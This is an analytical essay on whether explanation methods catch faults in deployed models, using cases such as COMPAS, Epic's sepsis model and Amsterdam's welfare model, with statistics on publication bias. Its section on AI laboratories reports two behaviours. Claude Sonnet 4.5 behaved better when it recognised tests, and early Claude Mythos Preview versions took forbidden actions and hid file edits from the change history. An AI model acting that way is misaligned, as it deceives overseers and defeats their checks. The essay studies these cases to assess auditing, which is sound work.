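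COMPAS raises a different difficulty because it is disputed whether the score was biased. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested within two years (45%) as medium or high risk. For white defendants, the figure was 349 of 1,488 (23%). Northpointe disagreed that this was bias, and the score looks even-handed on another measure, since 63% of the black defendants rated medium or high risk were rearrested, as were 59% of the white ones.

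Both sets of figures can be right because the groups had different rearrest rates. If p is the share of a group that is rearrested, v is the share of its medium and high ratings that prove correct, and s is the share of its rearrested members whom the score had flagged, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Among black defendants, 51% were rearrested, 63% of those labeled higher risk were rearrested, and 72% of those rearrested had been labeled higher risk. Together these figures give a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the same three figures were 39%, 59% and 52%, which give a false positive rate of 23%. An inspector who knew every weight in COMPAS still couldn't work out these figures, because they also depend on who gets arrested.

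In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. People can understand such a model without an explanation tool, but reading it would not reveal the unfairness.

Inspection could also have helped show whether COMPAS works as its maker describes. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum of two age variables and several subscales built from a questionnaire, but the company keeps the weights secret. If that description is right, the lowest score at each age should fall along a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted the Broward County scores and found a curve. They argue that ProPublica was wrong to assume a straight-line effect of age when it estimated the effect of race on the scores, though this doesn't change the 45% and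 23%, which are simple counts. Rudin and colleagues had to reconstruct the formula from incomplete data and can't confirm their version, but someone at Northpointe with the weights could have settled the question quickly.

### When the fault is in plain view

The Epic sepsis model is the hardest of the six cases for defenders of explanation methods. Its first version was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs that a person can read. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the company had settled on 50 variables, including medication orders (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

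Those orders were part of the trouble. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses antibiotics to predict sepsis is partly repeating what the doctor thinks. The invented bank's collections column was a fault of the same kind. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how far the model depended on information of this sort. They used the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 77,582 hospital stays it was:

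- 0.87 with every prediction up to discharge,
- 0.62 with only the predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis,
- 0.47 with only those made before any sign that doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it.

Earlier predictions also rest on less data, so the antibiotics may not explain the whole drop. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as one of several possible reasons for the model's poor results. Another is the target, the definition of sepsis the model was trained to predict. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients.

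Whether inspection missed a fault in Epic's model depends on what counts as inspection. Epic's developers chose the variables, so they knew that medication orders were among them, and in a loose sense they had inspected the model. By that definition, the case counts against readable models, because the people best placed to read this one saw the input and accepted it. By a stricter definition, someone must have gone through the weights looking for faults, and there is no evidence that anyone did. The stricter definition seems to me a fairer way to sort cases, but only slightly, because a method that shows people a problem they don't recognise is of limited use to them.

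Epic's replacement, released in 2022, combines many decision trees and is harder to read. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The comparison shows that a readable model can go into hundreds of hospitals with serious faults. It doesn't show that readability made the first version worse, because the new version also addressed the earlier concerns about method and hospitals could tune it to their own patients.

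### When there is no learned model

Some public failures involve a fixed rule that people wrote, so there is nothing for an explanation method to uncover. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. If they claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no income, they would appear to owe money.

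A feature importance method applied to this rule would correctly attribute the whole estimate to annual income, but it wouldn't reveal the faulty assumption that people earn evenly through the year. A few payslips would be enough to expose that. A failure like this shouldn't count for or against explanation methods. The same goes for many problems in the procedures around a model, such as those that Buszydlik and colleagues identified in Rotterdam.

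### Is non-use evidence against the methods?

A sceptic can reply that it doesn't matter whether anyone inspected these models. Organisations want to avoid scandals, so they would use explanation methods if these found serious faults with little effort. On this view, failures of models that were never inspected also count against the methods, because practitioners have judged that using them isn't worth the effort.

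The reply holds only if the organisation could have used explanation methods and did not. Among the six cases, only OpenAI's list of checks comes close to establishing that the methods were not used. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, after Broward County had adopted COMPAS and Michigan had started using MiDAS. Developers could read the weights of simple models long before then, but they could not have rejected LIME or SHAP before those tools existed.

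The organisation must also be harmed by the fault, or its choice is weak evidence of the value of finding one. Michigan charged people accused of fraud penalties of four times the sum in question and took money from their wages and tax refunds. The people it wrongly accused bore most of the harm, at least until the lawsuits and press coverage began. Raji and colleagues make the related point that internal audits tend to serve the concerns of regulators and customers. A company that sells software to the police will put their concerns before those of people in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

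The biggest problem with the reply is that it would also count against outcome audits. Before 2013, most American tools for predicting reoffending had undergone only one or two validation studies in the country, often by the people who built them, according to a review that ProPublica cites. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. The US government's regular tests of face recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, as Raji and colleagues point out, although the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Outsiders later found serious faults by comparing outcomes, so this neglect doesn't show that the method fails.

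An organisation's non-use of an explanation method is better evidence when it has the model, the skills and a strong reason to avoid the fault. OpenAI fits fairly well, since it could read its own model's internal activity and had to withdraw the update in public. The omission suggests that OpenAI did not treat such tools as a routine launch check in April 2025, although it also expected the update to be fairly subtle and had left out a simple behavioural test for sycophancy. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to its testers' impressions and consider an extra trial with volunteers. It did not mention explanation methods.

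## How far could the missing cases change the estimate?

Many software companies measure their defect removal efficiency, the share of defects they remove before release. Jones (1996), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, wrote that many top companies had used the measure since the 1960s. Jones (2011), a consultant who had worked on software quality at IBM, describes the procedure in a later article with the same title. The developer records every defect found during development, then adds those that customers report in the first 90 days after release. If the team found 90 and customers reported 10, the efficiency is 90%. Jones put the American average at about 85% in 2011, and the best projects at about 99%.

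The detection share has the same form but covers different faults. It counts only catches made with an explanation method, and it counts every escaped fault, whether or not anyone has reported it. Leaving out unreported faults would raise the share. An international benchmarking group waits only 30 days for faults to be reported, and Jones notes that its figures are higher as a result. The invented bank's loan model had one catch, the collections column, and one escaped fault, the address variable, which took 18 months to come to light. If the bank had counted only the faults known after 90 days, it would have scored 100%, although its inspector had caught only half of them.

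Outsiders don't have the developer's count. Suppose customers report 10 faults and the developer discloses nothing. Its efficiency is 0% if it found no others before release, 90% if it found 90, and 99% if it found 990. The ten reports are equally consistent with all three.

### Correcting for unequal publication

Let c be the number of catches and e the number of escaped faults, so that the detection share is c/(c + e). Let p be the publication rate of catches and q that of escaped faults. On average, the published record will contain C = pc catches and E = qe escaped faults. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

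c/e = (C/E) × (q/p)

The true odds of a catch are therefore the published odds multiplied by the ratio of the two publication rates. If journalists and companies both published half as much, the record would shrink but its odds would stay the same, because only the ratio matters.

As an invented example, take a record of 40 faults, of which 2 are catches and 38 escaped. The detection share then depends heavily on q/p:

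| q/p | True odds, catches to escaped faults | Detection share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 38 | 5% |
| 10 | 20 to 38 | 34% |
| 19 | 38 to 38 | 50% |
| 100 | 200 to 38 | 84% |

With the invented filter rates for the loan model, an escaped fault was about 6 times as likely as a caught one to become public, and about 16 times as likely to enter a database. Those ratios would give detection shares of about 25% and 45%, respectively.

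The 5% in the top row happens to match the share of incidents that internal monitoring detected in the study by Mumtaz and colleagues (24 of 480). The correction doesn't apply to that study because its sample contains no catches.

Antidepressant trials provide a real example of the correction. Drug companies must register trials in advance if they intend to use them to seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can count the unpublished ones too. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 such trials. The FDA considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable, but only 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the negative ones were published. Among the published trials, the odds are therefore 52 to 25 in favour of the drugs. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of the publication rates, 48% for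 negative trials to 98% for positive ones, gives the odds across all 105 trials, 53 to 52.

Reweighting can't correct for cases that are misclassified. Ten of the 25 published negative trials looked positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or changed which outcome was the main one. A paper on an explanation method could cause a similar error by crediting Shapley values with finding a fault that a colleague had already noticed in the data.

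### When nobody has published a catch

If the record contains no catches, the formula gives a detection share of 0% for any q/p, even though there may have been catches that all went unpublished. If there were c catches, each with an independent chance p of publication, the chance that none became public is (1 − p)^c. This is 5% when c is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With more catches than that, at least one would have been published more than 95% of the time.

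Doctors call this arithmetic the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication they have never seen in n patients may still have a risk of up to 3/n. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can't rule out a death rate of 1%. Surgeons know the number of patients and solve for the risk, whereas here one has to assume the publication rate and solve for the number of catches.

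Suppose 80 faults escaped and nobody published a catch. If each catch had a 1% chance of being published, there could have been up to 300 catches, and the detection share could be as high as 79% (300 out of 380). If the chance was 10%, there could have been up to 30 catches, and the share could be at most about 27%. The lack of published catches is therefore weak evidence about the detection share unless outsiders would probably have heard about catches. If the 80 were only the published escapes, and half of all escapes were published, then 160 faults escaped and the two limits fall to 65% and 16%.

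The calculation also assumes that each catch becomes public independently of the others. In practice, a company's lawyers may forbid it to publish any of its catches. If a few large firms make most of the catches and publish none, there could be far more than 3/p catches.

A record with no catches is also just as compatible with a detection share of zero, so the upper limit should not be read as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is better to be candid than conservative, and recommend a prior (a probability for each possible value before seeing the data) that uses whatever the analyst already knows. Supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting estimates. With 40 published faults and no catch among them, a prior that treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected share of catches in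 the record of 1 in 42. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 82. Both are nearly zero, but if q/p is 100, they translate into detection shares of about 71% and 55%.

### Assuming nothing about the unseen faults

A more cautious approach is to work out every answer that the data allow. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method, which economists call partial identification. For faults, it starts from an identity:

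share caught = (share caught among seen faults × share seen) + (share caught among unseen faults × share unseen)

The data don't cover unseen faults, so the share caught among them could be anything from 0 to 100%. The range of possible values for the share caught among all faults is therefore as wide as the proportion of faults that are unseen.

Suppose a regulator knew that 200 faults had existed, and the public record held the same 40 as before. Between 2 and 162 of the 200 were catches, so the detection share is between 1% and 81%. The range is 80 points wide because 80% of the faults are unseen. If the regulator then examined the files on 120 of the unseen faults and found 60 catches, the range would narrow to between 31% and 51%.

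Nobody knows the total number of AI system failures, though one way to approach it is capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two inspectors' findings to estimate what both missed. The unseen share could be close to 100%, so the estimate could fall anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such ranges worst-case bounds and stresses that they don't result from small samples, so a database with 4,000 public failures would have the same problem as one with 40.

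Manski argues that a wide range like this reflects what the data can support. Researchers can narrow it by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Not everyone finds such ranges useful. Manski recounts that the statistician Cochran, who had helped propose a similar analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, later decided that its figures were too large to be useful.

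In the example with 2 catches and 38 escaped faults, the fairly weak assumption that escaped faults are at least as likely to be published as catches (q/p ≥ 1) rules out any detection share below 5%. If q/p is between 5 and 50, the share is between 21% and 72%. If q/p is exactly 1, the share is exactly 5%. Statisticians would call this assumption data missing at random, and a sceptic who takes the detection share directly from the public record has made it, perhaps without noticing. Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

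Comparing similar groups can also narrow the range. If one bank's files show that its detection share is between 20% and 70%, a second bank's show that its share is between 50% and 95%, and we assume the two shares are equal, both must be between 50% and 70%. That assumption is plausible for two banks that use the same kind of model and the same validation firm, but it would be hard to defend for a bank and a hospital.

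Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases, which over-represent highly visible events. They want to know whether more automated systems do more harm, but unreported cases cause the same difficulty as in judging explanation methods. The bounds widen as the unreported fraction grows.

### How unequal would publication have to be?

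Sensitivity analysis works out what would have to be true to overturn a conclusion. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, developed a version for reviews that pool many studies. They calculate how many times more likely journals would have to be to publish positive, statistically significant results than other results for this preference to explain away the pooled finding. They don't try to estimate the actual ratio.

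The same can be done for the detection share. To reach a share s, the ratio q/p must be

q/p = s/(1 − s) × E/C

With 2 published catches and 38 escapes, a detection share of 50% requires escaped faults to be 19 times as likely to become public as caught ones. A share of 80% requires a ratio of 76, and 90% requires 171. If the ratio is at most 5, the share is no higher than 21%. The small number of catches adds uncertainty. At a ratio of 100, the example gave a share of 84%, but one fewer catch among the 40 cases would lower it to 72%, and one more would raise it to 89%.

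Mathur and VanderWeele also measured the ratio for scientific results, using 58 meta-analyses. On average, positive and significant results were only 1.17 times as likely to be published as others. They estimated that 95% of the true ratios were below 3.51, or below 9.94 in the worst of their four sources, a collection of work on developmental psychology. In the example, a ratio of 3.51 gives a detection share of 16%, and 9.94 gives 34%, so a sceptic could argue that most faults go uncaught even if publication bias is severe.

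But science is a poor guide to the ratio for software faults. Both kinds of result in that study came from researchers, who expect to publish, while an engineer who deletes a leaky column does not. Mathur and VanderWeele found less bias than they had expected, and their preliminary evidence suggests that the ratios were low because reviewers had included results that authors played down and had asked authors for missing ones. Incident databases have no comparable way of collecting catches. The ratio for AI faults could well exceed 10, and 100 is hard to dismiss, but nobody has measured it.

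### Why one ratio is not enough

Publication rates also differ by type of fault. In the *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) dataset of AI failures, 83% were of critical or high severity. The paper attributes this partly to choosing incidents with documented harm, and partly to minor incidents seldom appearing in court documents or regulatory filings. Of its 36 real public incidents, 19 were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Similar faults that nobody happened to review are presumably missing. For one class of failure, the researchers used invented cases because they found no public case with enough documentation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that databases built from news reports tend to miss the more technical incidents.

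The publication rate of catches also varies by sector. Srivastava and Sah point out that aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, while the equivalents for AI in healthcare and content moderation are less standardised. In academic research, where teams prefer to publish their catches, the ratio may even be below 1, in which case correcting for publication would lower the apparent detection share.

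Combining different kinds of fault can give misleading results. The following invented figures produce the same record of 2 catches and 38 escapes:

| | Severe faults | Minor faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Escaped | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Published catches | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Published escapes | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| q/p | 30 | 80 | 133 |
| Detection share | 50% | 91% | 87.5% |

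The ratio for all faults, 133, is higher than the ratio for either group because most of the catches are minor faults, which hardly ever become public, while a third of the escapes are severe ones, which often do. An analyst who applied the ratio for severe faults to the whole record would get a detection share of 61%, when the true share is 87.5%. Even the true share is not much use to a regulator, because it doesn't show that inspectors missed half of the severe faults.

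Trends are easier to estimate than levels because comparing two periods cancels out stable biases. Mengesha and colleagues use this in their work on AI harms. If the published odds of a catch doubled in two years and q/p stayed the same, the true odds doubled too, whatever the value of q/p. But q/p may change. For example, a law that made banks disclose their catches would produce a sudden apparent improvement even if inspectors worked exactly as before.

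### What the bias leaves untouched

We can establish that serious faults escape detection without knowing what share of faults are caught. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. If the manufacturer had caught a thousand other faults, that finding would still be true and the harm to those patients would be no smaller. Missing cases do affect estimates of what the average escaped fault is like, because more dramatic faults are more likely to become public.

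Outsiders exposed the problem in the care-management algorithm by comparing its scores with health records, so this comparison is a useful check whatever developers do in private. Their unreported catches matter only for claims that outcome audits find most faults or that explanation methods find few.

Detecting a very high share of defects can still leave a lot of harm. Jones works through a hypothetical project with 4,500 defects in which reviews and tests remove more than 98%. Customers still receive 76 defects, including 14 of high severity.

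### Catches that other checks would have made

Catching a high share of faults doesn't show that inspection is worth its cost, because other checks might have caught the same faults. Suppose an inspector catches 90 of a bank's 100 faults and the other 10 escape. If the bank's accuracy tests and outcome checks would have found 85 of those 90 anyway, the inspector only reduced the number of escaped faults from 15 to 10.

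Jones's hypothetical project illustrates how large the difference can be. People first read through the designs and code and find 85% of the defects, or 3,825. Four rounds of testing follow, each finding 40% to 47% of the remaining defects. If the tests found the same percentages without the reading, and repairs introduced no new defects, testing alone would leave about 460 defects, and reading plus testing would leave about 70. Only about 390 of the defects the readers found were therefore marginal catches, which testing would have missed. Jones also says that such reviews make the later tests more effective. With the weaker test results from another of Jones's examples, which has no reviews, the number of marginal catches rises to about 560, still only one in seven of the defects the readers found. These reviews did not use explanation methods, but the same reasoning applies to inspection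 with Shapley values.

How many catches are marginal depends on whether the checks struggle with the same faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give each fault a separate chance of being missed by each method. Write a for the chance that an accuracy test misses a given fault and b for the chance that an inspector does. Averaged over all faults,

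chance that both miss = average a × average b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose there are 100 faults, and the accuracy test misses 10% of one half and 90% of the other, so it finds 50. An inspector with the same two miss rates also finds 50 when working alone. If the same half is easy for both, 41 faults escape both, and the inspector adds only 9 to the test's total. If the inspector's easy half is the test's hard half, only 9 escape both, and the inspector adds 41. If the inspector's miss rates were unrelated to the test's, the inspector would add 25. Littlewood and colleagues also show that repeating one method always adds less than a calculation assuming independence suggests, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

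The collections column in the loan model is a marginal catch if the bank tests its model only on old loans. Those loans already have the column filled in, so the leaked information improves the model's score and the model passes. A test on new applications would probably expose the problem without the inspector.

Littlewood and colleagues add that a method can find many faults and still do little for reliability, because some faults cause far more failures than others. Suppose a model has 99 faults that each cause one wrong decision a year, and one fault that causes 1,000. An inspector who catches the 99 and misses the other has a detection share of 99% but prevents only 9% of the wrong decisions.

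## What is known about faults that developers caught before launch?

Developers seldom publish which check found which fault, and without that information no one can count the faults that one check caught and the others would have missed. Surveys show how many organisations inspect their models, and a few individual cases have become public.

### How many organisations inspect their models

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation methods, and they described what they hoped to gain from them. The rest described how their organisations used the methods. The main users were engineers and data scientists, who mostly used them to check models before deployment. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected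 by a decision.

Nobody in the study reported deploying a method that describes a model as a whole. The methods in use explained one prediction at a time, most often with feature importance scores such as Shapley values. Some faults are hard to see from single predictions. In the invented bank's loan model, each rejected immigrant's explanation would show a small deduction for a short stay at the current address, but a developer would have to compare many applicants to see whom the deduction hurt.

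One company, which the study calls Organization A, explains credit models for financial institutions. Data scientists there train a model to the accuracy they want, risk analysts put it through stress tests, and loan officers and other decision-makers look over its outputs. Organization A then computes Shapley values, and the risk analysts review them before launch. By then the model has already passed the other checks, so any fault the analysts find in the Shapley values is one those checks missed.

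The analysts want the model to use the same features a human would use for the same task. In the hypothetical bank example, they would probably reject the collections column and accept the address variable.

A review of this kind also depends on how people respond to odd-looking explanations. Organization A found that LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition, and it preferred Shapley values. The complaint may well be fair, since LIME relies on random sampling and can give unstable results, but a real fault would also produce explanations that surprise experts. A team that picks whichever method agrees with its experts will have fewer false alarms, but it will probably also catch fewer real faults.

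Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanation methods and how each organisation evaluated its method. All eight evaluations were based on technical properties, such as completeness, which for Shapley values means that the scores add up to the change in the prediction. None of the organisations judged a method by how many faults it had found, and Bhatt and colleagues don't count faults either.

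The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Most of the organisations describing their own use belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Some authors worked for Fiddler Labs and CognitiveScale, which sold explanation tools, and Fiddler Labs led the interviews with non-users. Even so, the study reports that explanation was sometimes treated as a box to tick, and one research scientist felt that "higher-ups" had been marketing it.

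*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a later and larger survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, covers 118 firms. Three-quarters of them used AI, and 81% of those, or about 72 firms, used an explanation method. Feature importance was the most common method (72% of AI users), followed by SHAP (64%). These figures support Belle and Papantonis's description of SHAP as an industry standard, at least in British finance.

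The percentages refer to firms, though, and a firm may have many models. The large international banks had a median of 49 uses of AI each, and a bank that computed Shapley values for only one of them would still count as a user. The survey doesn't separate checks before launch from explanations that firms produce later, for example to answer a customer's complaint, and it has no figures on faults. Models from outside suppliers are likely to be difficult to inspect. They made up a third of the AI in use, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of these models. The two regulators have continued the series with the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

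RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 between British regulators and the firms they supervise. Cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were slowing the deployment of AI, which led to calls for regulators to update what they expect of testing. These delays suggest that validators can hold up a launch and so have some power to act on what they find, but a slow approval doesn't mean that the model had a fault.

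### What American regulators ask of banks

Banking probably has the most formal checks on models of any industry. In the United States, the main reference was a 2011 guidance letter until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it, although an urgent business need can justify using it earlier with extra controls.

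Validation has three parts. Validators assess whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. They also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring the model after launch. Explanation methods are an optional tool for the first part. The guidance suggests that for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design. A bank can therefore validate a model fully without using explanation methods, so we can't infer how many banks use them from the fact that banks validate their models.

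So that findings are acted on, the guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. An inspector whom a sales manager can overrule lacks that standing.

A validator at the invented bank could notice the collections column by reading the list of inputs or testing the model on new loans. The guidance fits the address variable less well, because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Refusing immigrants who would have repaid costs the bank some interest, but most of the harm falls on the applicants. Laws against lending discrimination cover these applicants, and a bank may check for discrimination separately.

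The guidance is also not binding. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It said the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including the types the guidance excludes.

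### The pneumonia networks

In the best-known case, a medical research project in the 1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another model was a set of readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma.

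The rule described the records correctly, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A model that didn't account for this care could have sent them home. The researchers judged the neural networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

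The researchers found this fault without looking inside a neural network. The rule appeared in a different model trained on the same data, and they inferred that the networks had learned it too. This seems reasonable, since an accurate model would be likely to pick up a strong pattern in its training data.

Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. A network trained on the records predicts 5%. When researchers test it on other patients from the same hospitals, 5% of the asthma patients die, so the prediction looks correct. Then a hospital uses the score to send asthma patients home, and 20% of them die. A doctor could have exposed the fault by comparing the network's scores for patients with and without asthma, but only if the doctor had thought to check asthma.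 The case is therefore a strong example of a marginal catch.

The inspection was far from complete. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk by the computer scientist Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, describes similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Caruana believes the neural network had learned these too, but the rules of the 1990s did not include them. The researchers noticed them only much later, when they used a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. A person can see the predicted risk go down on the curve for heart disease.

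The rules had revealed one of at least three dangerous patterns. If the team had corrected how the network handled asthma and then deployed it, the other two would have remained. Dropping the network avoided all three, although the researchers knew about only one. A count of faults caught before launch would include only that one and miss most of the benefit of dropping the network.

The case became famous about twenty years later, when Caruana and others used it to argue for readable models.

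### A detector that looked at the wrong part of the face

Bhatt and colleagues report a smaller finding from a company they call Organization B, which analyses video of drivers' faces. The company had one detector for smiles and another for raised cheeks, trained on the same data with different labels. Explanation methods that locate the important part of an image showed that the cheek detector was relying on the mouth. The mouth helped predict raised cheeks because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

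The cheek detector would probably have scored well in a test on similar videos, because the clue would have worked there too. Clips of people raising their cheeks without smiling would have exposed the fault, and a tester who knew about faces might have thought to include some. The heatmaps exposed it without anyone having to guess the problem in advance.

The study doesn't report whether the detector was close to launch or what the company did about the problem, so this may not be a case of a fault caught before launch. Organization B generally tries to avoid such problems by training a separate model for each facial sign, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and combining the results in a simple model. Its engineers could review the heatmaps for one video but had no workable way to review them for 100 million frames, so they could easily miss a fault that affected only a small share of drivers.

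Outsiders know about the case because the company talked to researchers who kept its name out of the paper.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is often cited as a case where a company found bias in time. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported this in October 2018, citing five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built models to rate job applicants from their résumés. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models had been trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges.

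Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but it couldn't be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017.

Reuters did not report how anyone noticed the bias, so there is no good basis for crediting the discovery to an explanation method or for ruling one out. The detail about particular words suggests that someone had looked at what the models relied on. But an engineer could have learned the same thing by adding "women's" to a résumé and watching the rating fall, which requires only the model's inputs and outputs. Comparing average ratings for men and women might also have revealed the bias, though not which words were responsible.

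Amazon also had more than one reason to drop the project. The models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, so Amazon might have dropped it even if they had treated men and women equally. Accounts also differ on whether the tool had been launched. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but didn't rely on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

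### Amsterdam's welfare model

The sequence of events in Amsterdam is much clearer because the city released its files. The city's model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that might need investigation. Lighthouse Reports explains that investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that let officials see how each input affected the score. It is a modern form of the additive model that revealed the chest pain and heart disease patterns. The city said in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the algorithm made clear which data had led to a flag.

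The model was readable, but it gave biased results in testing, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city revised it and then piloted it on real applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

In both cases, comparing the model's results for different groups exposed the bias. The city had deliberately left gender and nationality out of the inputs, so there was no curve for either. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model adds a few points for each earlier benefit application, and that women have made more applications than men. The curve for applications would rise gently and look sensible to an official, and nothing on it would refer to women. Someone would have to compare the flags that women and men receive to find the effect.

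Neither of the biases Amsterdam found counts as a fault caught with an explanation method. The city found the first before launch by running its own audit of outcomes. The second had already reached real applicants during a pilot when the city found it. The readable design may have helped officials in other ways, such as choosing which inputs to keep, but it isn't what stopped the launch.

This case supports the sceptic more directly than most public failures do, because the developer had a readable model and was looking for bias. It also shows that a developer can run an outcome audit before launch, without waiting for journalists. Three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, later investigated the project. They reported, in an account also carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that the city disclosed several versions of the algorithm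 and data from the pilot after a public records request, which a private company would not have had to answer.

### Inspections at AI laboratories

AI laboratories release many of their new models with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes an inspection of the model's internal activity. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, described this as the first such audit of a frontier model, as far as the company knew.

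The inspection addressed a concern that good test results might overstate how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave in real use. The model often recognised that it was in a test, sometimes said so, and tended to behave unusually well in those cases. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to suspicion that a situation was fake, and found that some had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

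The model's own remarks had already shown that it could recognise tests. The inspection added evidence that this recognition partly caused the good behaviour, which would have been hard to establish from transcripts. This does not count as a fault caught before launch, because Anthropic released a model that could still tell when it was being tested, but it did affect how much trust to place in the other results.

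Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model occasionally took actions they weren't allowed to take and then tried to hide them. One version edited files without permission and made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the change history. Researchers found that internal activity associated with concealment accompanied such behaviour, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear. They were examining incidents they already knew about, so their analysis helped explain the fault rather than find it.

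Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because tests of its capabilities had shown that it was skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. So neither card describes Anthropic stopping a launch, or going ahead with one, because of something it saw in the model's internal activity.

An absence of delayed or cancelled launches would be weaker evidence against explanation methods than it may seem. A laboratory trains many versions of a model before it releases one. If an inspection reveals a fault in an early version, researchers can change the training data and continue without reconsidering the launch. Such catches would show up as changes to training, some of which system cards describe.

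### Which of these are catches?

The table sorts the five cases in which a model had a specific fault that the developer looked for or noticed.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Would ordinary tests have exposed it? | Catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia networks | Readable rules trained on the same data | Not a test of accuracy on past patients | Yes |
| Cheek detector | Methods that locate the important part of an image | Only with clips of raised cheeks and no smile | Unclear: no decision reported |
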